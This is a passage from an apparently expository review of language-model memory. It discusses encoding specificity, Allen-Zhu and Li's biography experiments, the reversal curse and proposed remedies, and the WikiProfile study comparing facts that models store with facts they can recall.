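Zeroing the listed words reduced word-for-word recall more than zeroing the same number of random words, except in the two Llama 2 models. In Olmo 2, zeroing the listed words in every head reduced recall sharply, while zeroing random words made little difference. However, across the models, zeroing the words on the existing method's list reduced recall the most. For *Alice*, that list included ordinary words such as "had", "in" and "be". Removing those words also did more damage to the models' writing in general.

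These results fit the idea that distinctive words act as cues to memorised text, but "dormouse" would make the next words much easier to predict in any story, memorised or not. Zeroing a word's key also gives the word an attention score of 0, which softmax turns into a positive weight, so it doesn't hide the word, contrary to what Dinh and colleagues assume.

### Memorised text and unanswered questions

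A proper test of encoding specificity has to control both what a model learns and what someone asks it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work in six sentences, always in that order. The full name appeared only at the start. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT and worked for Meta.

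Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested the models with the same kinds of question about the other half. The training data included biographies of the people in the test, but no questions about them.

After training on one biography per person, a model could predict the start of each fact in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, yet it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, answering 33% correctly. Larger models did no better, even after seeing each biography 1,350 times, but more varied training text did help.

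| Training text for each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One biography, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier was almost always right as soon as the person's name appeared.

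The variety had changed what the model linked the employer to. In a fixed text, the same birth date, city, university and subject always come before "Meta", so a model can predict "Meta" from these together without linking it to Anya. If the wording and order change, only the name reliably comes before the employer, so training links the employer to the name. The recall route of Geva and colleagues also requires this link, because the attributes gather at the end of the subject's name.

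The results fit the pattern that encoding specificity predicts. The model stored "Meta" in relation to all the text before it, and a question that contains only Anya's name omits most of that cue. Similarly, Thomson and Tulving's students studied "black" with "train" but then received "white" as the cue.

Whether this is a retrieval failure depends on what counts as the fact. The model can produce "Meta" when given the opening of the biography. But it seems never to have formed the direct link from Anya to Meta needed to answer the question, and none of the many kinds of fine-tuning that Allen-Zhu and Li tried brought it out. In that sense, this is a learning failure. The storage test by Calderon and colleagues gives a model the passage leading up to a fact, so it could count Anya's employer as stored even though no question about her would bring it back.

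A model doesn't need varied text about every person. When Allen-Zhu and Li included several biographies of some people in the training data, the model also answered more questions correctly about people with only one. With a single biography per person, mixing questions about half of the people into the original training raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%. Models trained on the internet see plenty of varied text and questions, so they should have this problem less often, and mainly with facts that few pages mention. Even then, retrieval works only from the person to the details. In slides for Part 3.2 of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, models that could answer questions about a person scored 0% when they had to name the person from the details.

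### The same question in other words

Researchers can't change the training text of most models, so they change the wording of the prompt. In 2020, Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues looked for better ways to phrase factual prompts. A year later, Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that models often gave different answers to paraphrases of the same prompt. Much of this early work used models such as BERT, which fill in a missing word instead of writing text from left to right.

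Newer models still have this problem. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four sets of factual and mathematical problems. Overall accuracy usually changed little between wordings, but models answered one wording correctly and another incorrectly on many questions, at rates that reached more than 23%. This may help explain why Calderon and colleagues found no effect of phrasing, since gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

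Researchers draw opposite conclusions from such results. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) summarises earlier paraphrase research as implying that models don't contain generalizable facts. *Same Question, Different Answers* found that models often answered at least one version of a question correctly, and it takes the inconsistency as a sign that they have the knowledge but don't retrieve it reliably.

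Answering one of several paraphrases of a question correctly is weak evidence that a model knows the answer, because a model that guesses at random among four options will get at least one of five paraphrases right 76% of the time. Models did somewhat better when they paraphrased the question themselves and used the several versions to answer it, which is better evidence of stored knowledge. They had no access to the correct answers while doing this, so the improvement must have come from something they had already learned.

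*Hallucination-R1* (2026) is more cautious. It studies questions that a model answers correctly in their original wording but incorrectly when paraphrased, and treats the mismatch only as a practical sign of unstable knowledge. The model might have answered the original correctly because its wording resembled a sentence from training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) uses paraphrases to test for this. If a model relies on familiar wording, its accuracy should fall when a question is reworded but still requires the same knowledge.

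Allen-Zhu and Li's classifier results suggest how a model could store a fact but recall it only for some wordings of a question. When each biography appeared in two random orders, a classifier could identify the employer from the name alone about 62% of the time, compared with 2% when the text was fixed. A fact that is only loosely associated with a name may be retrieved only when the question includes some of the words that surrounded the fact in training.

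## Recall in one direction only, in people and in models

Thomson and Tulving gave their students the cue "train" and asked them to recall "black". They never tested the reverse, with "black" as the cue for "train". Psychologists have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a pair learned in one direction should be recalled equally well in the other, and language models have given the question new importance.

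### Word pairs and the alphabet

Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued in 1962 that people who study the pair A–B combine the two items into a single whole, which either item can bring back, whichever came first. Psychologists call this associative symmetry. On the older view, people form separate links from A to B and from B to A, and either can be strong while the other is weak.

Many earlier experiments had found that people recalled B from A more easily than A from B. Kahana (2002), in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, explains that Asch and Ebenholtz distrusted these results because participants typically saw A and had to say B before it appeared, repeatedly. This gave them practice at producing B but not A, which would make B easier to produce at the test even if the link between them were equally strong in both directions. In the 1960s Bennet Murdock showed people short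 lists of word pairs without this practice and found almost equal recall in both directions. A 1966 review of the field concluded that researchers had greatly overestimated the difference.

Average recall can be equal in both directions whether people form one link per pair or two. Suppose a group recalls 60% of the pairs in each direction. If each pair has a single link, the group should recall the same 60% both ways. If each pair has two independent links, the group should recall only 36% both ways (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). Kahana therefore tested each pair twice. The correlation between forward and backward recall was close to 1, as was the correlation between two tests in the same direction.

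Aenugu and Huber point out that a participant with a good memory will do well on both tests, which raises the correlation even if the links are separate. Comparing it with the correlation between two tests in the same direction is a partial check, because good memories raise that correlation too. According to Caplan (2006), the correlation between opposite directions is nearly as high as that between two tests in the same direction.

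Symmetry may not hold for every kind of pair. In experiments with words that are already related in meaning, *The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory* reports that people could strengthen the forward and backward links separately. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, found that people recalled forwards better than backwards once they had studied three words in a row or a longer list. Most people, for example, recite the alphabet backwards slowly and with effort. Long practice in one direction can also make recall of pairs asymmetric. In 1970 Nancy Waugh had people recall well-learned pairs forwards 15 times, and they became faster. When she switched to backward questions, they were almost as slow as they had been at the start.

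Waugh's participants could still answer, however. Kahana describes a simple mathematical memory that could not. It represents each item as a vector and stores a pair by multiplying the two vectors into a table of numbers:

W = b aᵀ

Here a and b are the vectors for A and B, and aᵀ is a written as a row. The memory recalls an item by multiplying the table by the cue. If both vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, the cue a gives b(a·a) = b, which is correct. The cue b gives b(a·b) = 0, so B retrieves nothing. To recall A from B, the memory has to store a second table, a bᵀ. The linear layers of a neural network also recall in one direction only, because a training input retrieves its correction but not the reverse.

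### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues found that language models can behave like this one-way memory. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. For 30 of them, the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". A further 30 appeared in both orders, to give the model examples of facts that can be reversed. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings for each order. They then asked the model about the people in the two one-way groups, in wordings it had not seen. The table gives the results for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights.

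| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description word for word instead of a name. More than tripling the number of facts and the number of wordings still left the smallest GPT-3 at 0% in the reverse direction, and Meta's Llama 7B did no better than GPT-3.

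A model with zero accuracy might still link the film weakly to Daphne Barrington but answer with a name it had been trained to produce, as Gemini did in the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues. Berglund and colleagues therefore gave the model a description and compared the probability it assigned to the right name with the probability it assigned to a random name from the training set. They tested 12 fine-tuned models in four sizes and found no reliable difference in any of them. In 11 of the 12, the right name was slightly less probable than the random one.

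This is stronger evidence than the wrong answers. If the models had stored a link from the description to the name, it should have raised the name's probability, even if it was too weak to produce the answer.

They also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named the parent correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they then gave it those parents and asked for the children, it named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. GPT-4 had already named every parent used in the second test, so the gap is wider than the difference between 79% and 33%.

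The celebrity test is weaker evidence about direction than the invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. Tom Cruise also appears in far more text than his mother does, so her name might be a poor cue even for a model that recalls equally well in both directions. GPT-4's privacy training might also have prevented some answers, although older Llama models without that training showed the same pattern. Berglund and colleagues suspect that text in which the parent comes before the celebrity is rarer. Such text presumably exists for some families, which would explain why GPT-4 scored 33% and not zero.

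Evidence from ordinary pre-training also suggests that models recall in one direction. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training texts affected what models of up to 52 billion weights wrote. Texts in which A came before B had a large effect on whether a model continued A with B. Texts with the opposite order had far less effect, and seemed to help only by making B more likely in general. Texts with the English before the Mandarin also influenced translation into Mandarin much more than texts with the Mandarin first.

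### Why the failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt

Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, could reverse a statement given in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave the models three worked examples followed by a fact, then asked for the fact in the other order. The models scored between 96.7% and 100%.

Attention explains the difference. If the prompt gives the sentence about Daphne Barrington and then asks who directed "A Journey Through Time", the title in the question matches the title in the statement, and attention can retrieve the name from the surrounding words. The order of the name and title in the statement doesn't matter, because both come before the question. When the prompt doesn't state the fact, the early layers have to supply the name themselves.

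### What training changes and what it leaves alone

In probability theory, one direction of a fact does tell you about the other. If A is a name and B a description, Bayes' rule gives:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

Take an invented example with 1,000 names. Before training, each name is equally likely, and the model gives the film description a probability of 0.001 after any of them. So P(A) is 0.001 for Daphne Barrington, and so is P(A | B). Training on her sentence then raises P(B | A) to 0.9. If the probabilities for the other 999 names stay the same, the overall probability of the description becomes:

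P(B) = 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0019

Bayes' rule then gives P(A | B) = 0.0009 / 0.0019, or about 47%. Anyone who reasoned consistently from the new value of P(B | A) would raise the probability of Daphne Barrington, given the film, from 0.1% to about 47%. If they also knew that the film had only one director, they would raise it to 100%.

A language model computes P(B | A) and P(A | B) separately, by passing different prompts through the same weights. Training on the sentence changes the weights so that the model is more likely to produce the film after the name. Berglund and colleagues call this change myopic, because its size and direction depend only on predicting B from A. The change could also make A more likely after B, but it doesn't have to, and in their experiments it didn't, so P(A | B) stays near 0.1%.

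Strictly speaking, such a model doesn't violate Bayes' rule. It assigns probabilities to pieces of text, and "A is B" and "B is A" are different pieces of text. If nobody wrote the second sentence, a model that predicts text well should give it a low probability. Berglund and colleagues answer that people do write facts in both orders, often within one document, so a model that learned well from its training text would give the second sentence a higher probability after seeing the first. The 30 facts they supplied in both orders did not produce this effect in GPT-3.

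Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe the problem more generally. The probability of A and B together can be broken down in two ways:

P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

Each breakdown is a factorization, and both describe the same distribution. A text of six tokens has 720 factorizations, one for each possible order of its tokens. Ordinary training uses only the left-to-right order. Kitouni and colleagues found that larger models, reversed tokens and simple training with bidirectional attention all failed to solve the reversal curse reliably, but training that didn't depend on one particular order reduced it considerably. They conclude that the curse is an inherent failure of next-token prediction.

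Very small models show the same failure, so it doesn't depend on anything unique to large commercial ones. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) reports that the failure persisted when the researchers varied the number of layers, vocabulary size, name length and the way the model kept track of word order. Their explanation is that the weights are not symmetrical. The weight from A to B can grow while the weight from B to A stays the same, as in Kahana's table.

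In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, varied training text greatly improved answers to forward questions but didn't help the model recall a name from details about the person, because the name still came first and the model never had to produce it from what followed. They conclude that language models cannot do this kind of reverse search, regardless of model size or the amount of training data. They reported that GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed at it in May 2024.

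### Word order or ignorance of inverses

A model could also fail a reverse question because it doesn't understand the relation. Someone who reads "A is the father of B" can answer "Who is the son of A?" only if they know how "father" and "son" relate. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate this cause from the effect of word order.

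They trained small models from scratch on text about invented people. Most of the text gave family relations in both directions, so a model could learn that fathers have sons. They then taught it to answer questions about those people. For 500 other groups of people, the text gave only one direction, such as "A is the father of B", which let them ask two different questions about A and B.

"Who is the son of A?" requires the model to know the inverse of "father", but it keeps the original order, with A in the question and B as the answer. "Who is the father of B?" uses the same word as the text but reverses the order. If ignorance of inverse relations caused the reversal curse, models should find the first question harder.

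With suitable training, the models correctly answered over 95% of questions like the first, but accuracy fell far below that whenever the order was reversed. The models had the same trouble going from B to A in symmetrical relations such as "A is a friend of B", even though these have no separate inverse word to learn.

The 95% figure may overstate what the models understood. After the same amount of training, they scored near zero when the prompt introduced new people and required the same inference. They might have answered "Who is the son of A?" by producing whichever name had followed A in the text, without working out that fathers have sons. This would weaken the claim that the models had grasped inverse relations, but make order look even more important.

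When Zhu and colleagues included sentences about people's jobs in both orders, such as "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A", the gap between the two directions almost vanished. It was also nearly absent in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Zhu and colleagues consider their training of the diffusion model too immature to support more than this broad comparison. They worked with a few simple relations and sentences built from templates, and did not test whether the gap appears in a model already trained on ordinary text.

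### Two entries for one fact

The most obvious remedy is to write each fact both ways, and several research groups have automated versions of this, such as reversing the training text or shuffling its segments. Others have changed the training task. If such methods work, a model might store the fact as one unit that can be retrieved from either end, as Asch and Ebenholtz supposed people do, or it might just learn the same fact twice, once in each direction.

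*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares ordinary next-token training with two methods that hide part of a sentence. In the first, the model fills in the hidden words using the text on both sides of the gap, as BERT does. In the second, an ordinary left-to-right model is given the sentence with a gap and learns to write out the complete sentence after it, token by token.

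In each test, the models saw many facts in both directions during training, which could teach them that the relation was reversible. They saw the remaining facts in one direction only and had to answer the reverse question. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero. The table gives the accuracy of the other two methods on three sets of material, and the results when the researchers never hid the first entity.

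| Material | Filling gaps | Gapped copy, then full sentence | Either method, first entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sequences of symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The percentages don't allow a fair comparison between the methods, because the tests with nonsense words used BERT-Large and the tests with celebrities used Google's Gemma 3 4B. The last column matters more. When the model never had to work out the first entity from the rest of the sentence, it could not answer a single reverse question. Practice at producing the first entity was almost enough alone for the left-to-right models trained on symbols, but the gap-filling models succeeded reliably only when they had practised producing both entities.

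This suggests that the remedies work because they train the model in the reverse direction. The model still has to generalise a little, from a sentence with its first word hidden to a question that begins with the last word.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for signs that the successful models had stored each fact as a unit. They recorded the models' internal vectors at the point of the answer for 20 facts and their reverses. The vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, but they might still have been related in a regular way, just as the step from "king" to "queen" resembles the step from "man" to "woman" in some models. To check, the researchers subtracted each reverse fact's vector from the original's and trained a simple classifier to tell these differences from those between other pairs of facts. In the left-to-right model, the classifier could not distinguish the step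 to a fact's own reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. In the gap-filling model, it mainly confused a fact's reverse with other facts about the same entity.

They conclude that both kinds of model hold the two directions as separate entries. That is the most natural reading, but it depends on their not having found a connection. As they acknowledge, the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated connection might exist. Their two measures also give different impressions of which model groups facts more closely by subject, so the details of the arrangement are uncertain.

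If they are right, a model that has overcome the reversal curse has one link in each direction, as the older theory claimed people do. Correcting one link does not necessarily correct the other, as experiments with edited facts also indicate.

### One entity in two roles

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, doubt that next-token prediction causes the curse. They first gave each invented entity a single learned vector instead of a name made of tokens. Each fact consisted of an entity, a relation and a second entity. They trained ordinary transformers on many facts in both directions and on others in only one, then tested whether the models could supply the missing direction.

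The models clearly learned to reverse facts that they had seen in only one direction. Wang and Sun measured this by mean reciprocal rank, the average of a score that is 1 if the right answer is the model's first choice, 1/2 if it is the second, 1/3 if it is the third, and so on. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on their depth and the number of entities. Wang and Sun report the best score on the test facts from any stage of a very long training run, which somewhat inflates the figures but doesn't change the conclusion.

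Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and trained models to predict the names in the usual way. Accuracy on reverse questions fell to 0.0%, and changes to the architecture didn't improve it. The relations and the number of reversible examples were the same as before, so the change in names caused the drop.

Wang and Sun propose two reasons, both versions of what psychologists and neuroscientists call the binding problem, the problem of combining scattered information about one thing into a single representation. A model forms a representation of a person in its lower layers when the name appears in the prompt, and another in its upper layers when it is about to write the name. They suggest that training doesn't connect the two. The model then represents Daphne Barrington as the subject of a question and Daphne Barrington as an answer almost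 as if they were different people, so learning about the first does little for the second.

Their other reason is that names share parts, so learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about others. Let a and b be the vectors for two people, and let α and β be the activations in the layer that produces them. One training step then changes a by:

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

Here L is the model's error and η sets the size of the step. The first term moves a in the direction that reduces the error for that person. The second moves it in the direction that reduces the error for b, in proportion to how much the two activations overlap. If ‖α‖² is 1 and α·β is 0.3, then 30% of the correction intended for b is also applied to a. The activations for people called John Smith and John Stone could easily overlap in this way.

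To test the first reason, Wang and Sun trained models to predict the representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name. These models used the same kind of representation for an entity in a question and in an answer, and they began to reverse facts. To test the second, Wang and Sun varied how many people shared each first name or surname. Performance fell as more people shared a name, and in deeper models it dropped close to zero when 20 people shared each one. Adding a memory layer that kept the names apart greatly improved the models that predicted representations but didn't help those that predicted tokens.

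These experiments rule out the simplest version of the claim that a transformer cannot learn to reverse facts, but they don't yet offer a practical solution. Wang and Sun had to know in advance where in the model each entity's representation would form, and their memory layer relies on every name belonging to exactly one entity. In real text, people often share names or go by more than one.

### Sentences that add no facts

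Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added seemingly useless sentences, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data without changing the model or the training task. They call such sentences an identity bridge. A much simplified version of their mathematics shows how these sentences could help.

Consider a model with one pair of entities and a table of four weights. The columns stand for the entity in the question and the rows for the entity in the answer:

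| | Question about A | Question about B |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer A** | A to A | B to A |
| **Answer B** | A to B | B to B |

Training on "A is B" requires the weight from A to B to be 1. Many tables of weights satisfy this, and Ma and colleagues show that in a one-layer transformer, training favours the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size and complexity that tends to be lower when a table's rows resemble one another. If the weights from A to A and from B to B are 0, the norm is 1 when the weight from B to A is 0, and 2 when it is 1. Training therefore leaves the weight from B to A at 0.

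The identity sentences require the weights from A to A and from B to B to be 1 as well. The norm is now 2.24 if the reverse weight is 0, but only 2 if it is 1, because the two rows are then identical. So training fills in the reverse link by itself. In the finished table, A and B form one pattern that either of them can retrieve, much as Asch and Ebenholtz imagined. Ma and colleagues prove the corresponding results for many pairs at once, assuming, among other things, that attention is fixed and that the reverse relation's vector is the exact opposite of the forward one's.

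They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 1B on 100 invented marriages. After training on the husbands alone, the model answered almost none of the questions about wives. With the extra sentences, it answered about 50% of them. The result for parents and children was similar.

That success depended heavily on how they phrased the sentences. "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work at all, because the model learned a shortcut and often answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. They needed "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", together with "The name of Bob is Bob" and six copies of each fact about a husband. Accuracy also fell as the names got longer, from close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers to about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. This fits Wang and Sun's finding that names are part of the difficulty.

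Ma and colleagues stress that the model never trained on a reverse fact, and no sentence went from Bob to Alice. The sentence that worked may still have given the model practice at that step, even though it doesn't contain Bob's name. To process "Alice's husband", the model may have to retrieve Bob internally, and it then has to produce Alice after the word "wife". If it does retrieve Bob, the result agrees with Coda-Forno and colleagues, who found no reversal without practice at producing the first entity.

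### Retrieval failure or learning failure

For facts that researchers have taught a model in one direction only, learning failure is a better explanation than retrieval failure. Berglund and colleagues found no trace of the right name in the model's probabilities. In the one-layer model of Ma and colleagues, the weights that would have held the reverse link favour no name over any other. Every remedy so far changes the training, so its success shows that a model can learn a reverse link, not that it already had one. If the model has no link from the film to Daphne Barrington, its failure to name her when asked about the film is not a failure of the cue.

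One could object that the model has stored the fact and the film title is the wrong cue for it. Encoding specificity would predict this result, because the model learned to produce the title after the name and never learned to use the title as a cue. The model still has the forward record, since it can answer questions about Daphne Barrington. That record also contains enough information to answer the reverse question. Given a list of 30 names, a program could measure the probability the model assigns to the film title after each name and choose the name with the highest, which amounts to applying Bayes' rule at answer time. A multiple-choice question lets the model make a similar comparison itself.

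But the cue that retrieves this record is the name, which is also the answer to the question. When Tulving and Thomson's participants recalled "water" from "whisky", the cue didn't contain the answer. A comparable result for the reversal curse would be a prompt about the film that brought out "Daphne Barrington" without including any part of the name. Berglund and colleagues tried ten new wordings for each planted fact, and across them the right name was no more probable than a random one.

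The conclusion is less certain for facts that models learn from the internet, since some of these appear in both orders. GPT-4 named the child for 33% of the parents, so it had formed some reverse links. Some of its failures could come from links too weak for the question to activate, and others from links that never formed.

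## Measuring whether a fact is missing or out of reach

When researchers study a real fact rather than one they planted, they have to infer from a model's answers what it has learned. Calderon and colleagues built a test for this called WikiProfile, with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave it to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without thinking, and collected eight answers to every question, about 4.5 million in all.

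### Ten questions about one fact

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Glasgow band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The band comes before the bassist in Wikipedia's article, so the answer to a direct question is Paterson and the answer to a reverse question is Love and Money.

Two of the ten questions test whether a model has stored the fact. In one, the model reads the article up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. The other uses the same passage but replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist's name. Calderon and colleagues included the second version because a model trained to answer questions may continue a passage sensibly without stating the fact.

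Four questions come without the passage. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one version close to Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday language. The last four questions repeat these with four answer choices. The wrong choices for the reverse questions are the bands Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue.

Gemini-2.5-Pro marked the answers, and each question received a grade:

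g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Refusals and answers too vague to mark don't count. A model passes a question if g is above 0.5, so if it gives eight clear answers, at least five must be correct.

Calderon and colleagues say a model has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two questions with the passage, and knows the fact if it passes all four open questions without the passage. The criteria differ because producing a fact once, in any setting, is enough to show that the model stored it, whereas a model that knows a fact should give it however someone asks. Storage has its own test, so the account avoids the circularity that sceptics saw in encoding specificity.

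Models take the storage test without thinking, so they have less chance to reason their way to an answer. They answer the other questions both with and without thinking. Based on the results, each fact falls into one of five profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts in each for four of the models.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
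| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

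### Stored more often than recalled

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly all the facts but often failed to recall them without thinking. These failures covered 26–34% of facts according to the paper's results and table, though its introduction gives 25–33%. Even with thinking, both models failed on 11–12%. GPT-5.2, though newer, had encoded 92% of the facts and knew 57% without thinking, both lower than GPT-5's figures.

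From the smallest to the largest of Google's four Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to about 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling improves what a model stores more than what it can access.

The same figures can be read more favourably, because larger models recalled a much larger share of the facts they had encoded. The 1B model directly recalled only 6% of them, the 4B model 24%, the 12B model 37% and the 27B model 47%. Recall failures became more common largely because larger models had encoded more facts.

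Calderon and colleagues found no reliable difference in overall success rates between two wordings of a question. They ran 104 statistical tests, one for each combination of 13 models, thinking on or off, and four pairs of questions, and corrected for the number of tests. However, overall success rates can stay the same even when results on individual facts change.

### Any of two, all of four

Passing one of two questions is easier than passing all of four, so the definitions alone could create a gap between what a model has encoded and what it knows. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage, and that its results on different questions are independent. It would pass at least one of two questions for 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²), but all of four for only 66% (0.9⁴). A third of the facts would look stored but out of reach, even though the passage made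 no difference. GPT-5's actual figures were 95% and 62%.

A model that fails a question in one wording will usually fail it in the other, so its successes aren't independent. If it always answered either all the questions about a fact correctly or none of them, the difference in rules wouldn't matter. Actual results fall somewhere between independence and that extreme.

Chance variation in the eight answers adds to the problem. A model that gives the correct answer 60% of the time will get at least five out of eight right in only 59% of cases. If it had the same 60% rate on every question, it would seem to have encoded 84% of facts and to know 12%. At a true rate of 90% the effect almost disappears, so it mainly affects facts that a model gets right about half the time.

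Calderon and colleagues' best reply was to repeat the analysis with five other thresholds, the strictest of which required a grade above 0.99. The strongest models still seemed to have encoded nearly all the facts. The easy rule of passing at least one of two questions can't explain that result. A model with a 90% chance of giving each answer correctly would get all eight answers to a question right only 43% of the time, and would manage this on at least one of two questions 68% of the time. With the passage in front of them, the strongest models must have been right almost every time.

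They also checked the marking with a second grader based on GPT-5, which agreed with Gemini on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. Treating vague answers differently barely changed the profiles, and resampling showed that eight answers were enough to estimate the share of facts passing a question to within about half a percentage point. These checks support the averages, but an individual fact can still end up in the wrong profile.

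None of these checks relaxes the requirement to pass all four questions, which greatly affects GPT-5's results. Without thinking, GPT-5 did not meet it for about 35% of the facts it had encoded, but it failed the direct questions for only 17%. About half of its apparent recall failures therefore come from the reverse questions alone, and whether those are failures of recall is disputed. The storage test can't settle this because it always asks for the entity that comes second in the article. Calderon and colleagues made no reverse version because the passage would often contain the answer. A model that had learned a fact in one direction only would pass the storage test, fail the reverse questions and count as a recall failure.

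### What the passage gives away

The storage test uses long passages as cues, with a median length of 100 words, and a reader might guess some endings without having met the fact before. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro remove passages whose endings were easy to guess. Its instructions included the example of a passage that gives the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz, after which the reader must name the country on one side of it.

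Other examples in the instructions are less clearly tests of stored knowledge. One acceptable passage describes the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens and stops just before naming the event whose opening and closing ceremonies it hosted, the first modern Olympics. A model could work this out from knowing that those games took place in Athens, even if it had stored nothing about the stadium. In another, the passage associates a dangerous American football tackle with a player called Roy Williams, and the model has to give the press's name for the rule against it, "The Roy Williams Rule", which it could guess from the passage. Calderon and colleagues kept the examples they used to develop the instructions out of the final test, but similar passages may have got through.

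Gemma3-1B, the smallest model, was given the same passages and passed the storage test for only 14% of facts, which suggests that most passages did not simply give their answers away. But GPT-5 could probably infer many answers that Gemma could not, because it has more related knowledge to combine with a passage.

Tulving and Pearlstone dealt with the same difficulty by estimating how many words their students would have guessed correctly from the category names. A comparable check for language models would use passages about events after their training. Any correct endings would have to come from the passage and from other things in the training data.

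A model may also need much of the passage to produce a fact, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models did after training on a single biography of each person. WikiProfile would count such a fact as encoded, even though the model may never have formed the link needed to answer an ordinary question.

### Rare facts

Language models make more mistakes about obscure subjects, and in ten of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested, the gap between rare and popular facts was much larger in recall than in encoding. Researchers have long known about these mistakes and have usually blamed a lack of capacity to store so much detail. The study compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages in its test with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a difference of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly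 recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a difference of about 21 points. The three models that didn't show the pattern were the smallest Gemma models.

They conclude that rare facts are mostly stored but hard to recall. The contrast between storage and recall depends partly on the measure, because encoding was so close to 100% that there was little room for a gap between rare and popular facts. In terms of failures, Gemini-3-Pro was 11 times as likely to have failed to encode a rare fact as a popular one, and only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall it. The first ratio is unreliable, since the 0.5% of popular facts it failed to encode is only about two facts, but it is a reason not to read much into the 5-point gap in encoding.

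Calderon and colleagues are probably right that many rare facts are in the weights, but why they are hard to recall is less clear. A fact from an obscure page may have appeared in training in only one or two wordings, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed to link details to names under those conditions. The model would then recall the fact when given the passage it came from but not when asked a short question, as Calderon and colleagues found. Repeating a rare fact in varied wordings during training might help as much as better retrieval methods. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in a model's training text.

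### Choosing an answer and producing it

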